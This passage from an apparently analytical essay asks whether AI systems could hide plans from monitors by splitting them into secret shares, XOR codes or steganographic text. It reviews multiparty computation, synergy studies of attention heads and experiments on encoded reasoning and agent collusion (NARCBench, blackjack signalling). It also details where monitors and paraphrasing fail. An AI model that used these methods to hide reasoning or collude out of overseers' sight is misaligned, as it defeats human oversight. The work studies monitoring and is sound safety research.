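It is also weaker when losses are small. The 90-of-100 scheme survives the loss of any ten shares, which might be plenty for a slightly noisy system. If a monitor divides its shares into halves of 50, neither half gives any information about the secret. But the halves have ten shares' worth of information in common, about 67 bits, so the monitor could discover that they are related, as with the pairs of shares in the 3-of-4 scheme.

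Finally, a system may be protected only against particular losses. Suppose a dealer stores a one-bit secret S at two sites, using a separate coin flip, Y₁ or Y₂, to hide it at each:

| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Y₁ | Y₁ XOR S |
| Site 2 | Y₂ | Y₂ XOR S |

The secret S survives the loss of either site, so a monitor that treats each site as a block can recover S from either block. If the monitor instead puts the sites' first parts in one block and their second parts in the other, the blocks still share one bit, Y₁ XOR Y₂, but it is independent of the secret. The secret would not survive the loss of either of these blocks, so the argument gives no guarantee for them. Choosing the right blocks requires knowing which losses the encoding can survive.

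### Putting a plan together

A system may need to combine the parts even without noise. Suppose a plan is the XOR of X and Y. Before the system can follow the plan, some component apparently has to compute X XOR Y, and that component's output then contains the whole plan. A monitor that checks each part separately could detect the plan there, even if it found nothing in X or Y alone.

*Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, a post on an AI safety forum, expresses a similar hope that reasoning an AI hides from its overseers will leave traces in its internals. Karpov described how this could happen when a language model counts in a hidden code. In his account, the model has to decode the previous digit, work out the next one and encode the result each time it writes a symbol, although he also suggested that it might calculate the whole sequence in advance.

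Information theory supports a limited version of this argument. If knowing the secret S helps to predict an action, then I(S;action) is greater than zero. Processing can't create information about S, so whatever the system uses to choose the action must contain at least that much. If the choice passes through a single component, that component contains the information.

However, this may happen only at the last moment, and the action may reveal very little. If a plan has 1,024 possible versions but affects only a choice between two actions, the action reveals at most one of the plan's ten bits. Cryptographers have also shown that the system can make that choice without reassembling the whole plan, which makes the argument much weaker.

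### Adding secrets without combining them

Secure multiparty computation lets several people compute a result from private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) proved that n people can compute any function this way. If everyone follows the rules, no group of fewer than n/2 people learns anything beyond its own inputs and results, even if its members pool everything they see and have unlimited computing power. The paper was an extended abstract, and *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) supplied the missing details.

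In their method, each person divides their input with Shamir's scheme, and everyone then computes on the shares. Addition is the easy part. Suppose four holders already have shares of 7 from the line f(x) = 7 + 4x modulo 11. A second dealer shares the number 3 among them, using g(x) = 3 + 5x. Each holder adds their own two shares:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
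| Share of 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The sums lie on the line f(x) + g(x) = 10 + 9x. Holders 1 and 2 can recover the total as before by going back one step from share 1, which gives 2 × 8 − 6 = 10.

Nobody reconstructed 7 or 3 to get this answer. Until the holders reveal their sums, each has seen only one point on each line, and those points fit every possible pair of secrets equally well. The holders also didn't need to communicate while adding. To multiply a secret by a known constant, each holder multiplies their own share by it. The holders can therefore compute any weighted sum with known weights without communicating, whatever the threshold. The same is true of XOR shares, since XOR is addition modulo 2.

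### Why multiplication takes cooperation

To multiply 7 by 3, the holders might try multiplying their shares:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product modulo 11 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The correct answer is 21, which is 10 modulo 11 and coincidentally equals the sum. The product of two lines is a parabola, here 10 + 3x + 9x². If holders 1 and 2 treat it as a line, they get 2 × 0 − 8 = −8, or 3 modulo 11, which is wrong. With a third holder, the formula for a parabola gives 3 × 0 − 3 × 8 + 1 = −23, or 10 modulo 11.

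Multiplying by a third shared number would produce a cubic, which takes all four shares to determine. Multiplying by a fourth would produce a quartic, which takes five shares, more than there are. The holders therefore need to turn the parabola back into a line with the same value at x = 0. Dropping the x² term leaves 10 + 3x, whose shares are 2, 5, 8 and 0, and any two of these recover 10.

No holder can calculate their new share alone. Holder 1's new share, for example, is half of their own product, plus holder 2's product, minus half of holder 3's. Halving modulo 11 means multiplying by 6, so this comes to 6 × 0 + 8 − 6 × 1 = 2. To keep the products private, each holder splits their product into fresh shares and sends one to each of the others. Each holder then computes the weighted sum on the shares they have and sends the result to holder 1, who recovers only the total.

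The holders also have to add randomness. If both secrets were 0, for example, the slope of the new line would always be 0, so the shares would reveal more than they should. Before dropping the x² term, each holder chooses a random parabola that is zero at x = 0 and gives each holder one of its values. The holders add these values to their products, which randomises the slope without changing the answer.

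With four holders, each round of dealing takes twelve messages. Ben-Or and colleagues assumed that every pair of holders has a private channel, so their guarantee doesn't cover an overseer who reads all the channels. That overseer sees enough shares of each value to reconstruct it.

Later work made the process less conspicuous by reducing the number of rounds, which in the original method grows with the longest chain of operations. Bar-Ilan and Beaver (1989), in *Non-cryptographic fault-tolerant computing in a constant number of rounds of interaction*, kept the expected number of rounds constant for any finite function.

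### The honest majority

Multiplication also explains the limit of n/2. To keep any group of t holders from learning anything, the dealer needs a polynomial of degree t. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2t, and determining it takes 2t + 1 shares. There must be at least 2t + 1 holders, so those who pool their information must be a minority. If some holders might also break the rules, they must be fewer than a third of the total, the same limit as for correcting errors in Shamir's shares.

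A case with two people shows that a better protocol can't avoid the limit of n/2. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is 1. If Alice has a 1, she already knows the answer, so the conversation must look the same to her whether Bob has a 0 or a 1. The same is true for Bob. Each person's messages can depend only on their own bit, their own random choices and what the other has said so far. So if Bob's bit makes no difference to his messages in any conversation that could occur when Alice has a 1, it makes no difference in the same conversation when she has a 0. Two zeros would therefore produce the same conversations as two ones, although the answers are different. With n people, one half of the group can play Alice and the other half Bob.

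This limit restricts which threshold schemes the holders can use for general computation. With threshold k, multiplication requires at least 2k − 1 shares, and a secret is redundant over two halves if there are at least 2k. So a scheme that allows multiplication with perfect secrecy has enough shares for a monitor to find the secret in two separate blocks, unless it has exactly 2k − 1 shares.

The same trade-off applies when the holders want to avoid communicating. Ben-Or and colleagues noted that the holders need to reduce the polynomial's degree only when it is about to exceed n − 1. With 100 holders and a threshold of two, they could multiply 99 shared numbers before exchanging any messages. But any two holders can recover any of those numbers, so each number is redundant over 50 separate pairs.

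With additional tools, holders can compute even if most of them are faulty. Goldwasser and Levin gave a method that uses oblivious transfer. In the usual version, a sender offers two messages and the recipient receives one, without the sender finding out which.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone without the key add and multiply encrypted numbers but not read the result. Unlike computation on shares, it doesn't require several holders to cooperate, but its security depends on attackers having limited computing power, and it is usually much slower than ordinary computation.

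### The result still has to appear

None of these methods hides the output from whoever has to use it. In the protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues, the holders finish by sending their shares of the answer to one person or to everyone. If the answer determines what a system does next, the system has to reconstruct it before acting, and an observer can see the action.

An observer who sees an output may not be able to tell which inputs produced it. In the addition example, where both secrets are whole numbers from 0 to 10, someone who sees only a total of 10 can narrow the 121 possible pairs to eleven. If the second secret was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, this total gives no information about the first.

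## Experiments on whether trained networks spread information this way

Unlike secret-sharing schemes, which cryptographers design, a neural network's internal codes come from training. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce its errors. This method provides little signal for finding an XOR code, because a nearly right code does no better than a completely wrong one. In experiments, training can find XORs of a few inputs but has difficulty with XORs of many. Researchers have also measured synergy inside trained language models, though without looking for hidden messages.

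### Learning an XOR from examples

Suppose a network has to output the XOR of bits 1 and 3 in a string of random bits. A network that outputs the XOR of bits 1 and 2 uses one of the two correct bits, but its accuracy is only 50%, no better than chance. The XORs of any two different groups of random bits are uncorrelated, so accuracy doesn't show whether a guess is getting closer.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) analyzed how this affects training. (This is Ohad Shamir, not the inventor of the secret-sharing scheme.) They considered a target chosen at random from all 2ᵈ possible XORs of d bits. The gradient gives the direction and size of each change to the weights. They proved that the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared length of at most G²/2ᵈ, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds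 to its weights. For 30 bits, the typical length of that part is at most about G/33,000, and estimating the gradient precisely enough to detect it would take roughly a billion random examples.

The experiment used networks with one hidden layer of 10d neurons, enough to compute any XOR of d inputs. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d grew, and at around 30 inputs the networks did no better than chance. A larger network would not solve the problem, because the proof applies to every architecture.

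The result concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, but a modest number of individual labelled examples is enough to identify the XOR by solving linear equations. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proved that gradient descent can learn XORs efficiently if it uses small batches and starts from carefully designed weights. These weights don't depend on the target XOR, but they are unlike the random weights that training normally starts from.

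### Small groups and long plateaus

The task is easier when the XOR involves only a few of the inputs. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on XORs of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. It tested 15 network designs with many combinations of batch size, starting weights and error measure. For every combination, at least one learning rate gave perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, also succeeded but were less reliable with small batches.

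The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the number of inputs, with an exponent proportional to the size of the group. If the exponent were 4 for groups of four, going from 30 to 1,000 inputs would multiply the number of steps by more than a million. The growth was steeper for larger problems.

In most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is slightly different for the inputs that belong to the group, and that training slowly amplifies this difference. A random search could also produce a sudden drop, but it would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million trials did. A developer who watched only the error rate would see no sign of the growing difference until the network had almost learned the XOR.

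These experiments supplied both the code and the correct answers. A network that hid a plan in XOR shares would have to learn both to write the shares and to combine them. Until it could combine them, the shares would not improve its output, so there would be little training pressure to preserve them. A plain copy of the information would be useful much sooner.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, similarly conjecture that networks rely on redundant information early in training and develop synergistic representations only after training happens to find a coordinated set of weights. They suggest that this could explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later starts to generalise. They cite one study that partly supports the conjecture.

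### Help with the intermediate steps

Training can find larger XORs if it also rewards intermediate progress. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several small images, each showing a straight line that sloped up or down. The network had to output whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even, which is the XOR of the slopes.

One version received only the correct final answer, and the other also received the slope in each image. The second learned much faster. The first stopped making progress as the number of images grew, even though the researchers gave it 20,000 training steps and the second only 2,500.

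A trainer can also break a long XOR into short ones. An XOR of 30 inputs can be computed in 29 steps that each combine two bits, so supervising every running total replaces one very hard problem with 29 easy ones. Riedl and Rosas suggest that written reasoning helps language models in a similar way, by moving partial results into the text. An overseer can read these partial results, but they may reveal little about the final answer. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, each running total before the last is independent of it.

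More supervision can also hinder learning. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) studies a task in which a model is given a star-shaped graph and must write out the arm that leads to a specified target. Changing the target changes the whole answer. Standard training supplies the correct path up to each step, so the model can learn to predict most steps from the previous one without learning to choose the right arm.

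### A bias against sensitive functions

Transformers have particular trouble with XORs of many inputs. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin explain this through sensitivity, the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped alone. For 101 random bits, the sensitivity is 101 for XOR, about 8 for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

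A transformer can represent the XOR, but Hahn and Rofin proved that the weights that do so are isolated. If the input is long enough, a tiny change to these weights tends to produce a very different function with much lower sensitivity. Recurrent networks don't have this difficulty. Later work by Vasudeva and colleagues, which *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* cites, looked beyond yes-or-no functions and found that lower sensitivity was associated with greater robustness and with solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights.

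These findings support Wentworth's conjecture that training favours robust solutions. They are evidence against codes that need many parts, but they do little to rule out codes that need only a few, since an XOR of two inputs has a sensitivity of 2 whether the network has ten inputs or a thousand.

### XORs that a linear probe can read

A linear probe, being a weighted sum, fails on XOR if a layer contains only the two separate bits. But a layer may also contain a neuron that is active only when both bits are 1. This neuron supplies what the probe was missing, because

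X XOR Y = X + Y − 2 × (X AND Y).

In 2024, researchers debated how often this happens in language models. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind had suggested that a model with linear representations of two features will usually also have a linear representation of their XOR, even if the model has no obvious use for it. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, thought this very unlikely and tested it experimentally. He reported in a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, that Shah had been right.

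A linear probe of a whole layer can therefore act as a joint monitor for some pairs of features. But the probe's success does not show that the model uses the XOR, which might be a by-product of non-linear neurons mixing many features.

These extra XORs can also mislead a monitor. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect false statements, using only examples without the word "not". The label "false" and the label "false XOR contains 'not'" agree on every example, so the probe could learn either. If it learns the second, it will give the wrong answer for every statement that contains "not".

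The number of neurons in a layer limits how many XORs it can represent linearly. Suppose a model tracks 1,000 features that behave like independent fair coin flips, and a layer has 4,096 neurons. XORs of different groups of features are uncorrelated, so linear probes that use these neurons and a constant can't estimate all of them well. Averaged over the 499,500 pairs of features, a probe can explain at most 0.8% of the variation in a pair's XOR. For groups of three, the average limit is 0.0025%.

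A layer can still represent selected XORs well. Forty features form only 780 pairs, so a layer of this size can represent the XOR of every pair. But a monitor that relies on linear probes will miss most XORs of three or more features unless the model has computed them.

### Synergy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured synergy directly in trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The parts they studied were attention heads, which move information from earlier words to the current one. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead studied experts, which are sub-networks that each process only some of the words.

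The researchers gave the models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar corrections to stories about comforting a friend, and had them write 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in reply to each. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, a single number. They then estimated, for pairs of heads, how much information about the pair's next values was redundant and how much was synergistic.

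Heads in the middle layers had the most synergistic interactions, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Untrained networks did not show this pattern. It emerged gradually in Pythia-1B, a model with public snapshots from different stages of training.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also disabled heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' predictions more than disabling them in random order. In a second test, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads did, and adding noise to redundant heads lowered it least. The paper shows the size of these effects only in graphs.

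In a training experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the researchers used reinforcement learning but allowed only half of the attention heads to change. Training the most synergistic half gave better results than training a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations, or the most redundant half, by about 5. Each group had only five runs. The standard deviations measure variation between runs, so with little variation, a gap of 5 could still be a small difference in accuracy. Supervised training on worked solutions showed no significant difference between the groups.

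Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same pairwise measure on ten school mathematics questions and found a similar pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. Disabling the heads with the highest scores again did the most damage, and disabling the most redundant heads did the least. The pattern changed somewhat when they measured the layers' other main components, the multilayer perceptrons, where synergy rose more gradually and peaked later.

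### What the pairwise score counts

A high synergy score doesn't necessarily mean that two heads combine information. According to Riedl and Rosas, the January study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues measured redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information the two heads give. As the earlier example of two coin flips showed, this kind of rule can treat different information as the same.

Suppose heads A and B behave like two unrelated coins that never change. Each predicts its own next value perfectly and says nothing about the other's. The table shows how many bits the current values give about the next ones:

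| Current values | Next values of both | Next value of A | Next value of B | Smaller of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Smaller of A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues' formula takes the first number in each row, subtracts the second and third, and adds the fourth. This gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 for the four rows. Combining these results in the same way gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 bits of synergy.

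Suppose that A and B change at random but their XOR stays the same. The top-left entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1 bit. Two heads that don't affect each other therefore score higher than two heads that preserve a hidden XOR.

Rosas is an author of both the January study and the review with Riedl. According to the review, the smaller-amount rule may not be suitable in general but can serve as an upper limit on redundancy. Since R − Syn is fixed for two parts, the rule also gives an upper limit on synergy.

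The experiments that disabled heads don't resolve this ambiguity. Heads that do separate jobs have no backups, so disabling them would cause more damage than disabling redundant heads, even if the heads with separate jobs never combined information.

### Triples of heads

In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. He studied three smaller and mostly older models, GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, on 500 school mathematics problems. For each problem, he recorded the sequence of words that each attention head attended to most.

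He then calculated the interaction information for groups of three heads in the same layer. His sign convention is the reverse of R − Syn, so a negative value means redundancy exceeds synergy. Every triple he computed had a negative value, including one in GPT-2 at about −5.4.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. For GPT-2 and BERT, Bouchaffra examined only the first layer, and Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found early layers mostly redundant. His measure compares heads across different problems, while theirs follows heads from one token to the next. His measure also gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy. If three heads all repeat the same 2 bits and also hold a 1-bit XOR, the result is −1, and the XOR can't be detected from that number.

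The sample size is a more serious problem. Nearly all the pairwise results for BERT were 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. This is the highest value that 500 examples can give, and it occurs when no head has the same record for any two problems.

A list of 500 people with their passport and bank account numbers would give the same result. Each passport number in the list identifies one account, even though the two numbers are unrelated. The apparent redundancy in BERT may therefore come from having too few examples for such long records.

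The same effect could explain the GPT-2 result. One head in the triple had less varied records than the others. If the other heads' records were all unique, the formula would give the negative of that head's entropy, which is about 5.4 according to the pairwise results.

Bouchaffra's pruning experiment gives better evidence that some heads are dispensable. Removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest scores raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38. But the scores used only single heads and pairs, so the experiment doesn't test his claim about triples.

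### Measures that cover a whole layer

Gutknecht and colleagues applied their averages of redundancy and vulnerability to whole layers. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and rounded its activations to eight levels so they could calculate the information exactly. Three of its hidden layers had five neurons each.

In these layers, redundancy about the correct digit rose sharply at the start of training, while vulnerability fell as training went on. Later layers were more redundant and less vulnerable than earlier ones. In a second network, which compressed and reconstructed pictures of faces, the narrowest layer was more redundant when it had more neurons.

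Gutknecht and colleagues suggest that networks store information more redundantly when they have spare capacity, and think this makes them less sensitive to small changes in their input. The result fits the idea that redundancy is common, but it concerns the digit or face that the network has to process. A message with a different target could be stored in another way.

Results across studies are mixed. Riedl and Rosas cite studies in which synergy increased as networks learned more varied tasks or combined different kinds of input. These studies and the one on digits use different networks and targets, so they don't show that training generally makes networks more redundant or more synergistic.

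| Study | Parts | What it recorded | Size of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Attention heads or experts | Length of output at each token | Pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention heads and other layer components | Length of output at each token | Pairs |
| Bouchaffra | Attention heads | Words with the most attention | Pairs and triples |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | Neurons and image filters | Activations rounded to eight levels | Whole layers |

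### From synergy to hidden plans

Ordinary calculation produces synergy without concealing anything. Suppose a network adds two coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The total has 1.5 bits of entropy. Each flip alone gives 0.5 bits of information about the total, but the two together give all 1.5, so at least 0.5 bits are synergistic.

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) give a similar example from written reasoning in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*. If one step calculates 3x and the next calculates 2y, a reader needs both to find 3x + 2y. They use redundancy between steps to detect when a model repeats itself, and treat synergy as a sign that a step contributes something new.

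The synergy in the middle layers could have an equally ordinary explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave models word patterns that follow the same rule with different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained linear probes to recognise the rule from one set of words and tested the probes on the other set. The probes worked best in the middle layers, so at least some of the information there is about general patterns and is easy to read.

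A plan split among three heads by XOR would not appear in any pairwise measurement. Recording only the length of each head's output could miss even a two-part code, because vectors of the same length can point in different directions. Disabling a head might destroy the plan, but a mathematics test would reveal this only if the plan affected the answers.

To find a secret-sharing code, researchers would need to know a specific secret and show that a group of parts reveals it while each part alone reveals almost nothing. None of these studies of language models measured this, so their results are not evidence for or against a model having hidden a plan. The studies also examined what ordinary training produces, but cryptographers have shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect.

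## Experiments on hidden messages in model text and among agents

Hidden messages in text are easier to study than hidden codes in activations, because an experimenter can plant a known message and check who recovers it. Researchers have tested single models whose written reasoning gives a monitor less information than it gives the model, and groups of agents that secretly work together. Few of these experiments involve anything like secret sharing, so the relevance of each one depends on how its message is structured.

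### Keys, conventions and split messages

A hidden message can depend on a key, as in the prisoners' coin flips, so that the text alone reveals nothing about it.

A message can also depend on a convention that two partners have learned or agreed on. Suppose Alice mentions the weather whenever the answer to Bob's question is "yes". A monitor that reads one conversation may not notice, but the text contains the answer. If the monitor later learns the true answers to 100 questions, it will find that they match the mentions of the weather every time. If Alice and Bob instead used a new random bit each time to decide whether the weather meant "yes" or "no", the answers would match only about half the time, however many conversations the monitor collected.

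A sender can split a message into shares and put each share in a different transcript, so that no single transcript contains any of the message.

### Early evidence

Motwani and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "secret collusion" for AI agents that hide their cooperation from their overseers. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Motwani and colleagues showed that the leading models of the time could encode hidden information in natural-sounding text. Also in 2024, Mathew and colleagues found that simple hidden signals can emerge when training rewards the wrong thing, even if nobody asks the models to collude.

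Two papers from 2026 concern messages that a reader of the transcript can't detect. Rippin and colleagues reported that language models can perform secure steganography. Pang and colleagues described what they call undetectable collusion among agents.

Strange-looking text is poor evidence of a hidden message. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) reproduce a passage of oddly worded reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model and say it's unclear whether the model was encoding its reasoning or just writing strangely. Cachin's definition of security assumes that the warden knows what innocent letters look like, but nobody has a collection of reasoning known to be innocent to compare the passage with.

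### What two readers gain from the same text

Anwar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two readers of the same text. The receiver knows the suspected code. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. Each reader attempts a task with the text and without it, and the improvement in its score measures how much useful information it got from the text. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised gap:

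normalised gap = 1 − (sentinel's improvement ÷ receiver's improvement).

This measure is zero if both readers benefit equally and one if only the receiver benefits. Unlike mutual information, it depends on what the readers can work out in practice.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track a series of coin flips while writing its reasoning in four code words. The reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model that had learned only two of the code words gained 37 points from the same text, so the normalised gap was 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. With a model that had learned none, the gap was 0.92.

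In another test, the researchers enciphered a growing share of the words in a model's reasoning before showing it to the sentinel. The normalised gap rose from 0 to 1, even though the cipher was simple enough to undo by hand and the text still contained all the original information. The sentinel had to answer immediately, so it could not decode the text first. When sentinels had more time to reason about a text with two code words, they worked out the meanings more often and the gap narrowed.

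The sentinel's general ability also affected the result. A smaller sentinel sometimes benefited more than the receiver from lightly enciphered reasoning because it needed more help with the task. This made the gap between them negative, which could mask a small amount of hidden information.

In the most realistic test, GPT-4.1 had to solve a programming problem while inserting a backdoor that a secret input would activate. The researchers trained it on 2,000 to 6,000 examples to write its reasoning in a cipher, then asked it and several sentinels to recover the secret input from that reasoning. The gap between the model's performance and the sentinels' grew with the number of training examples. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family could partly decode the cipher, or because GPT-5 had stricter safeguards.

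In a control experiment, the researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each loan from its own summary. In the training data, the decisions depended on the applicant's nationality. The model learned to convey this through the tone of its summaries without mentioning nationality. A model without this training predicted the decisions from the summaries just as well, with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The measure leaves out this kind of objectionable influence on decisions because any capable reader could pick up the signal.

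The result also depends on the task. When a cipher left numbers readable, the gap was near zero for solving maths problems but large, on the same texts, for detecting statements that the model knew it was being tested. An auditor therefore has to guess what a hidden message might be for.

All these experiments tested ciphers or conventions, in which the text itself contains the message. None used a fresh random key as long as the message. Anwar and colleagues created the codes themselves because they thought current models' abilities were only beginning to emerge. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the results provide little evidence about how well newer models can hide information without such training.

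### Rewriting the text

An overseer can also try to remove hidden messages by having another model paraphrase the text. If a text improves the receiver's accuracy by 50 points and the sentinel's by 5, a paraphrase that destroys the hidden content might reduce the receiver's gain to 5, while one that translates the code into plain language might raise the sentinel's to 50. Either paraphrase closes the gap, but only the second lets the overseer read the message.

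Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to produce the second kind of paraphrase, rewarding it for reducing the gap in the coin-flip task and penalising it for changing the receiver's answer. The model nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the text more useful to the sentinel. A paraphraser trained without the reward for reducing the gap did not achieve this.

Training the paraphraser required a receiver that could already read the code. The code words also kept the same meanings throughout, so the paraphraser had a fixed translation to learn. If the sender had used a one-time pad, a paraphraser without the key could have destroyed the message but not translated it.

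Rose and colleagues cite a finding by Mathew and colleagues that paraphrasing can fail to remove hidden signals that emerge in training. A good paraphrase preserves a text's meaning, so it may also preserve a signal that depends on that meaning.

This complicates a test that Anthropic has used to check whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to encode its reasoning. The test involves paraphrasing the trained model's reasoning, then training one copy of the original base model on the reasoning itself and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the wording may have contained something useful that paraphrasing removed.

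Anwar and colleagues say that Anthropic is the only leading developer to have published an evaluation of this kind, but find its results hard to interpret. The two copies could perform equally well either because the hidden content survived paraphrasing or because neither copy learned to use it. The first copy could also perform better because the paraphraser accidentally left out ordinary reasoning steps. Anthropic acknowledged such problems when it described the method.

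### Detecting collusion from activations

Rose and colleagues tested whether activations can reveal collusion that a transcript conceals. Their benchmark, NARCBench, puts four language-model agents in a group and, in half the runs, tells two of them to collude. The colluders plan in a private channel before joining the others in public. The benchmark has three sets of tasks:

- **Committees.** The group discusses one of 50 scenarios and votes between two options, while the colluders push for the worse one.
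- **Unfamiliar tasks.** These include sabotaging a code review, manipulating a share price and slanting a news story.
- **Blackjack.** One colluder keeps track of the cards and signals the count through ordinary table talk, so that the other can adjust its bets. The colluders invent a new convention for each of 20 games of eight hands.

The researchers trained linear probes on the committees and applied them to the other tasks without further training. A probe scores how closely each agent's activations resemble a colluder's, and the monitor combines the agents' scores or activations into one score for the run.

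They report the results as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen run with collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run. A monitor that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks collusion higher has an AUROC of 1. The table gives the lowest and highest results from five ways of combining the agents:

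| Model | Committees | Unfamiliar tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

*GPT-OSS produced usable collusion in only three of the six kinds of unfamiliar task.*

The best method differed between models. Comparing the agents' activations with one another gave the best result for GPT-OSS in blackjack but the worst for DeepSeek-R1. Someone who had to choose a method in advance might therefore get much worse results than the highest ones reported.

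A monitor with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate. On the unfamiliar tasks, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This figure is uncertain because there were at most 36 honest runs. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 36 runs could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

The blackjack task was much harder for monitors that read the transcript. Strong Claude models couldn't tell runs with collusion from runs without it unless they had seen examples of that type of signalling. When given examples from the committee task instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of the 20 runs with collusion.

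Blackjack tests conventions, in which a feature of the table talk signals the count. An overseer who knew the cards could look for features that followed the count, but eight hands provide little evidence. Suppose the count is either high or low in each hand, and a feature, such as whether a player asks a question, is equally likely to be present or absent. By chance, one such feature in 128 will follow the count, or its opposite, in all eight hands, so a monitor that checked 1,000 unrelated features would find about eight false matches.

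The colluders in the committees plan in a private channel and hide no messages in the public text, so a probe that detects the colluders has detected something about the agents' situation or intentions.

### From one agent's score to a score for the group

Suppose the four agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.2 and 0.0. The simplest method takes the highest score, 3.0. Another subtracts the average of the lower two from the average of the upper two, which gives 2.8 − 0.1 = 2.7. If an unusual topic raised everyone's score by 2, the first method would give 5.0 but the second would still give 2.7. Rose and colleagues proved that the second method is equivalent to a standard statistical test, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, if exactly two agents collude and the scores are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

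In practice, a monitor won't know how many agents are colluding. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) adapts a method that compares every possible group of suspects with the remaining agents and adjusts for the group's size. For the scores above, it gives 1.8 for the top agent, 2.7 for the top two and 1.7 for the top three, so it selects the top two.

For any given size, the most suspicious group consists of the agents with the highest scores, so the method needs only 999 comparisons for 1,000 agents instead of checking every group. This shortcut works because each agent's score is informative on its own, so it wouldn't help find XOR shares.

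Group comparison didn't improve detection in Mohsin and Rahman's main test either. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probe caught 86% of collusion attempts when they used the highest single score and 76% when they used the group comparison.

Two of Rose and colleagues' methods use the agents' activations directly. One joins them into one list and applies a linear classifier, which, like any weighted sum, largely fails on XOR. The other measures the average similarity between pairs of agents by multiplying their corresponding activations and adding the products. If two agents represented their shares as +1 or −1 in the same position, one of these products would equal the XOR. But the method adds thousands of products, so this one would barely affect the total.

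Larger groups also made detection harder. With eight Qwen3 agents instead of four, the best AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the number of colluders. In blackjack, it remained close to 1.

### Being told to collude and deciding to collude

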